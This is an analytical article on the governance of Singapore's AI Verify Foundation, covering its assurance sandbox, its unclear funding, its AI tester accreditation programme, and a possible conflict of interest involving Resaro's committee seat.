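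The main general finding was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. EDB quoted Kundu as explaining that the technology "is not good enough for us to blindly trust". The finding is useful, but it also serves the commercial interests of the 16 firms that sell such expertise.

The pilot also influenced the foundation's other work. IMDA and the foundation used its lessons in a "starter kit", a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the kit covers five risks:

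- false or invented answers;
- decisions that treat some people unfairly;
- harmful or unsuitable output;
- leaks of private or confidential information;
- inputs that someone has designed to make the system misbehave.

Moonshot now includes the kit's core benchmarks. A hospital or airport in the pilot may therefore have affected what the software tests without writing code or having a vote on the roadmap.

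### Taking part without joining

In July 2025 IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. According to the foundation, the sandbox had covered 14 sectors and 12 "geographies" by May 2026, when the foundation also described the latest 13 case studies. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and medication doses, and Guardrails AI tested it. The Thai company KBTG had its internal chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters.

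Many organisations in the sandbox are members, but membership does not seem to be required. Nanyang Technological University's medical school took part in the same round with a voicebot that trains students to show empathy and gather information from patients. The general members' statements included none from the school in August 2026 but included one by December. Unless the foundation was slow to publish that statement, the school joined after testing.

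IMDA's undated annex, *List of Participants in Sandbox*, also shows why participants can't be assumed to be members. It lists 16 organisations, including Anthropic, NVIDIA, AWS and Resaro. AWS and Resaro are premier members, but Anthropic and NVIDIA are not, and neither appears by name in the general members' statements.

Participants contribute to the AI Verify Foundation's work whether or not they are members. They do not have to use the foundation's tools or follow every part of the starter kit, but the foundation asks them to explain why they chose another tool and which parts of the kit they found irrelevant. A company that pays no membership fee and never attends a meeting can therefore tell the foundation where its tools fall short, which members' endorsements rarely mention.

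## Who pays, and what accrediting testers changes

The AI Verify Foundation has published very little about its funding. The kinds of support it receives are fairly clear, but the amounts are not. The sources of that support matter more now that the foundation accredits firms that sell AI testing, because one of the first five accredited also has a vote on its Governing Committee.

### Fees and accounts

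The membership charter lists no fee, and the foundation does not appear to publish even a blank membership agreement. The AI Verify Foundation invites organisations to find out how to join but gives no price for either tier, so it is unknown whether members pay anything. Premier members could have to pay a large annual fee, commit engineers' time, or contribute nothing.

The foundation's accounts would settle this. The foundation appears to be a public company limited by guarantee, which normally has to file audited accounts with ACRA, and anyone can buy copies. IMDA's own financial statements, which begin on page 75 of its 2023/24 annual report and page 100 of the 2024/25 one, may also help. The notes to a parent body's accounts usually list its significant subsidiaries and its dealings with them, though a small subsidiary may not get a separate line. In the main text of the later report,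 IMDA reports more than 30,000 downloads of Project Moonshot but does not appear to give the foundation's budget. Figures for members' fees, IMDA's spending on the foundation and the foundation's total costs are not readily available.

Money is easier to trace in a consortium funded by membership fees. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's umbrella group for open-source AI projects, publishes an annual price for premier membership, which includes a seat on its governing board. The board approves the budget, so the companies that pay the most help decide how to spend the money, and a company that dislikes the result can stop paying. The AI Verify Foundation's charter gives its premier members no vote on the budget. Threatening to leave would put little pressure on IMDA if their fees are small or zero, but if fees cover most of the costs, these members have more influence than the charter suggests.

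### Staff and code

Much of what the foundation receives may never appear in its accounts as cash. For example, if Microsoft paid an engineer for six months to write a new test, the foundation would receive only the code, under a free licence.

IMDA seems to support the foundation at least partly by providing staff. In 2025 the agency advertised under its own name for a product analyst to work on the foundation's toolkits. The advertisement, *AD/SM, AI Product Analyst (AI Verify Foundation)*, describes the foundation as "an open-source initiative under" IMDA. A 2024 advertisement for a job at the foundation combining business development, partnerships and marketing offered a place in "a growing start-up team in government". IMDA officials also run the foundation and lead the engineers who build its software, so IMDA probably employs many of the people who do the foundation's work.

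That still leaves open who ultimately pays the IMDA staff. IMDA could lend them for free, give the foundation a grant to cover their salaries, or bill the foundation for their time. If it bills the foundation, members' fees could be funding their wages.

### Help with the cost of testing

IMDA and the foundation have also planned to pay out some money. They charge nothing for guidance or introductions in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, and the tester and its client agree any fee between themselves. The foundation accepts that testers may want to earn money from the sandbox, particularly if they have already done a free test there or in the pilot that preceded it.

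According to the same set of answers, IMDA and the foundation are "working towards partial funding" of the testers' fees. They would pay the company that builds or deploys the application, and one criterion would be that the test is carried out in Singapore. Suppose a tester charged a hospital S$40,000 and the scheme covered half, though no share has been announced. The hospital would pay S$20,000 of its own money, and the tester would still receive the full fee. The lower cost to customers would also make tests easier to sell.

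There is no sign that the payments have begun. In late November 2026, 16 months after the sandbox opened, the foundation still described itself as "working towards" them. Its staff may not have updated that answer, since the timeline on the same page stops in July 2025. But they had added a section on accreditation, and an agency handing out grants would have good reason to advertise them.

There have been few tests to subsidise. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reports 30 sandbox applications since February 2025, when the pilot was announced. That total probably includes the pilot's 17 organisations, which would leave only about 13 applications for the sandbox itself.

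### What accreditation covers

Josephine Teo, the minister who had launched the foundation, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 18 May 2026. She said companies that want to test their AI "naturally ask the question: who can I trust as a tester?" (Md Nur, *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*). The foundation planned to start in the third quarter but started two weeks late. On 14 October IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

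Before the launch, the AI Verify Foundation said it would charge no application or accreditation fees, so that cost would not keep capable firms out. This avoids a common problem, because an accreditor that depends on fees has a reason not to reject applicants. It also means IMDA, the members or both must cover the programme's costs.

The foundation assesses each applicant on five points:

- technical competence, which means checking the specific tests a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models;
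- good standing, including a relevant track record and a commitment to business activity in Singapore;
- financial sustainability;
- operational readiness and capacity;
- business scope, meaning whether the business that the firm declares matches what it can actually do.

Most of these are questions a careful buyer would ask any supplier. The commitment to Singapore has no obvious bearing on how well a firm tests AI, but it fits IMDA's role of developing the local industry.

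Accreditation is valid for 12 months and covers specific skills. Ng said it does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). For example, a firm might be accredited to test whether a chatbot invents answers, but not to test an agent that makes payments.

The programme also leaves out audits of how a company governs its AI, although such process checks were half of the original AI Verify framework. It excludes continuous monitoring, later changes to a system, and risks that arise from connecting the system to other companies' software. If a bank's chatbot passed an accredited firm's tests in January and the bank replaced the underlying model in February, the test result would not cover the new version. The AI Verify Foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that the buyer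 remains responsible for any remaining risk.

The standard may soon become harder to meet. On the day of the launch, IMDA released a starter kit for testing AI agents. Testers who follow it examine the result, the steps the agent took and whether it stayed within its permissions. Firms must apply for renewal each year, and renewal takes account of any changes to the programme's standards. The foundation could therefore require the first five firms to show by October 2027 that they can test agents, though it has not announced that it will.

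### A tester on the Governing Committee

Resaro, which sells AI testing, now has both the foundation's accreditation and one of the nine votes on its Governing Committee. The other four accredited firms have no vote. PwC, which competes with Resaro for testing work, is only a general member.

Accreditation has commercial value. The foundation offers accredited firms "curated opportunities and introductions" to organisations looking for testers, and a chance to help develop testing standards. Yet the charter does not require representatives to declare an interest or leave the room when the committee discusses something that affects their employer. Committee meetings are confidential by default, so outsiders would not know if Resaro's representative had stepped out voluntarily.

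The charter doesn't give the committee any say over individual applications, however, and there is no evidence that Resaro voted on its own application. The more realistic worry is that Resaro could influence the programme as a whole, because the committee advises on the foundation's strategy, which could include how quickly to accredit more firms and which skills to recognise next. If the committee discussed extending accreditation to agents, Resaro could argue in private for a timetable that suited its own preparations, and its competitors would not be there to object.

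Resaro may also have had an advantage in seeking accreditation. The foundation checks technical competence against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit. Moonshot includes the kit's core benchmarks, and Resaro says it helped to design Moonshot. But Resaro's work on the foundation's tools is also a good reason to accredit it, and would make it a strong candidate under almost any fair process.

The large technology companies on the committee have their own interests, since they sell AI systems that accredited firms may test. Chee reports that IMDA and the foundation consulted more than 20 companies and testers on the kit for agents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company that sells agents may prefer tests that its products pass easily, but it also needs tests that its customers believe. These companies have many more votes than Resaro, but none of them gains as directly from accreditation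 as a testing firm does.

### Who decides

The AI Verify Foundation promises applicants "an independent accreditation process". It does not appear to have said publicly who makes the decisions, or whom the process is independent of. A firm first emails the foundation and has a short conversation or fills in a questionnaire. It then submits an application with supporting documents for review.

Salaried staff at IMDA or the foundation probably assess the firms that apply for accreditation, as two recruitment advertisements from around June 2026 suggest. Adecco's *AI Testing & Assurance Manager (Public Sector)* was for a manager to run the accreditation of AI testing firms, from reviewing applications to "accreditation decisions and annual renewals", at S$7,000 to S$9,400 a month. BGC Group's *AI Testing Accreditation Manager* described a similar job on a one-year contract. Neither recruiter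 named the employer, but the duties closely match AI TAP, which the foundation calls the first programme of its kind in Asia. The staff may not make the final decisions, because the BGC advertisement mentions both making decisions and preparing recommendations.

If staff decide, Resaro has no direct part in judging its competitors, which would be a safeguard. But the staff have competing duties too. In the job Adecco advertised, the same manager would write the criteria, assess firms against them and support the growth of the testing industry. The recruiter also asked for a "network within Singapore's AI ecosystem", so the person hired may already know some of the firms applying for accreditation.

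ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for bodies that accredit testers and certifiers, is stricter. It requires that different people assess an application and decide on it, and that no single interest dominate the arrangements for protecting impartiality. The foundation has not said that AI TAP follows this standard. It thanked unnamed industry partners for their feedback in shaping the programme in its launch announcement, listed in AI Verify Foundation's *News*. Firms that later applied may have been among them. Consulting testers on a new testing standard is sensible, but it makes it more important that the people who decide on applications are separate from those who assess them.

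The first results are hard to interpret. In May, Md Nur named seven firms that had expressed early interest, and all five accredited firms were among them. The other two, Advai and Ernst & Young, may not have applied, or the foundation may still have been reviewing their applications in October. A refusal could mean that the foundation has high standards even for a large accounting firm, or that it was protecting Resaro from a competitor. The foundation does not appear to publish refusals or an appeals procedure, and neither it nor Resaro seems to have responded publicly to the question of a conflict of interest.

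The conflict would become more serious if the sandbox's subsidies began and IMDA limited them to clients of accredited testers. Resaro would then have a vote in an organisation whose approval helped determine which testing firms benefited from public money. A rule requiring committee members to declare their interests and leave the relevant discussions would take little effort, and six of the nine premier members could probably add it to the charter.
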